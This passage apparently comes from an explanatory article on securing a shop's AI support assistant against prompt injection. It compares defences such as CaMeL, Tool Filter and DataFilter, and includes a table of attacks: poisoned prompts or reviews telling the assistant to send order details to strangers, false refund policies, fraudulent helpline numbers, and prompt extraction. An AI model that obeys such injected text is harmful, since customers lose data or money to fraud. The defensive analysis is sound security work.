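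These checks also work if the prompt is hostile. Suppose the unread second page of the prompt tells the assistant to email every order summary to a stranger. The model may follow the instruction, but the email tool doesn't let it enter an address. Plan-then-execute and CaMeL wouldn't help in the same way. They assume the developer's instructions are trustworthy, so a poisoned prompt would shape the plan itself.

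### Which attacks still work

| Attack | Old assistant | Redesigned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A customer types someone else's order number | May show the order | Finds no order |
| A review asks for order details to go to a stranger | May send them | Cannot send them |
| A customer makes the reply contain code | Code may run in the chat window | Window shows the code as text |
| A customer claims that a sound lid is chipped | May pay 50 pounds, repeatedly | May pay up to 50 pounds in a year |
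| A review states a false refund policy | May repeat it to customers | May repeat it to customers |
| A poisoned prompt gives a fraudulent helpline number | May give it to every customer | May give it to every customer |

A customer who lies to get a refund for an undamaged lid hasn't necessarily injected anything, and he might fool a human clerk too. The annual limit caps how much his fraud can cost the owner. She could require a photograph for every refund, but she would then have to look at all of them.

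False statements are harder to contain, because the assistant's job is to produce text and every customer may believe it. The false helpline number is the worst case in the table because it needs no tool or link, and customers would read out their card details over the telephone. The owner can have the software remove any telephone number that isn't the shop's, but she can't list every harmful sentence to filter out.

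For policy questions, she could borrow the paper's design for a chatbot that answers from medicine leaflets. The model only finds the relevant passage, and the software displays it word for word. Customers would then see the shop's actual returns policy, whatever a reviewer or the prompt's author wrote. Someone could still trick the model into choosing the wrong passage or leaving out an exception. Map-reduce would also keep a reviewer's false policy out of the replies, but the assistant could no longer tell customers in detail what buyers wrote.

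Other attacks still work. A thief with a customer's password can do whatever the customer can. People can also get the assistant to write poems at the shop's expense or print its prompt, so the owner should keep secrets out of the prompt and limit the number of messages per day.

### Do the limits cost too much?

Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that designs outside the model require considerable engineering and suit only a narrow set of tasks. They say these designs lose the most usefulness when the data are meant to influence what the agent does next. One design they tested, Tool Filter, has the model pick the tools it needs before it receives any untrusted data. It held the success rate of fixed attacks to 6.9 per cent or less, but the agent completed 68.0 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 81.4 per cent without the defence. DataFilter lowered completion of the same tasks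 by only two points, which gives developers who want a capable general assistant good reason to prefer it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their patterns reduce what an agent can do, but think the trade-off is worthwhile for agents with a defined job. Support assistants fit that description better than most agents. An assistant that handles an inbox may need to act on instructions in other people's emails, but a shop's assistant should never let text in a review or delivery note determine which tool it uses. When the next step depends on data, such as a parcel's delivery date, ordinary code can choose it.

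Some of these limits also make the assistant much less useful than others do. The login check and the fixed email address barely affect honest customers, though guests have to click a link. Context-minimisation takes away more, because a model that never receives the customer's own words can't acknowledge that the broken dish was a wedding present. A list of approved requests takes away the most, because the assistant can't help with questions nobody foresaw, and answering those is the main reason to use a language model instead of a menu.

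A benchmark figure like CaMeL's can't settle this for a shop, because AgentDojo's tasks are not customer service tasks. But if a loss of that size meant that 7% of the shop's 20,000 yearly chats needed a person, the owner would have to handle 1,400 more chats a year, or about four a day. She might find that tolerable, while a company with 20,000 chats a day would have to hire staff. The company also has more to lose from an attack, and it has engineers who can build narrower checks.

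Whoever controls the software has to do the engineering work. Narisetty and colleagues note that Progent can work with an existing agent without changes to its internals, but the shop's owner can't install such a layer in a commercial plugin. She can ask the plugin's developer whether the order tool checks the login and whether the email address is fixed. If not, she can switch off those tools and have the assistant pass such requests to her.
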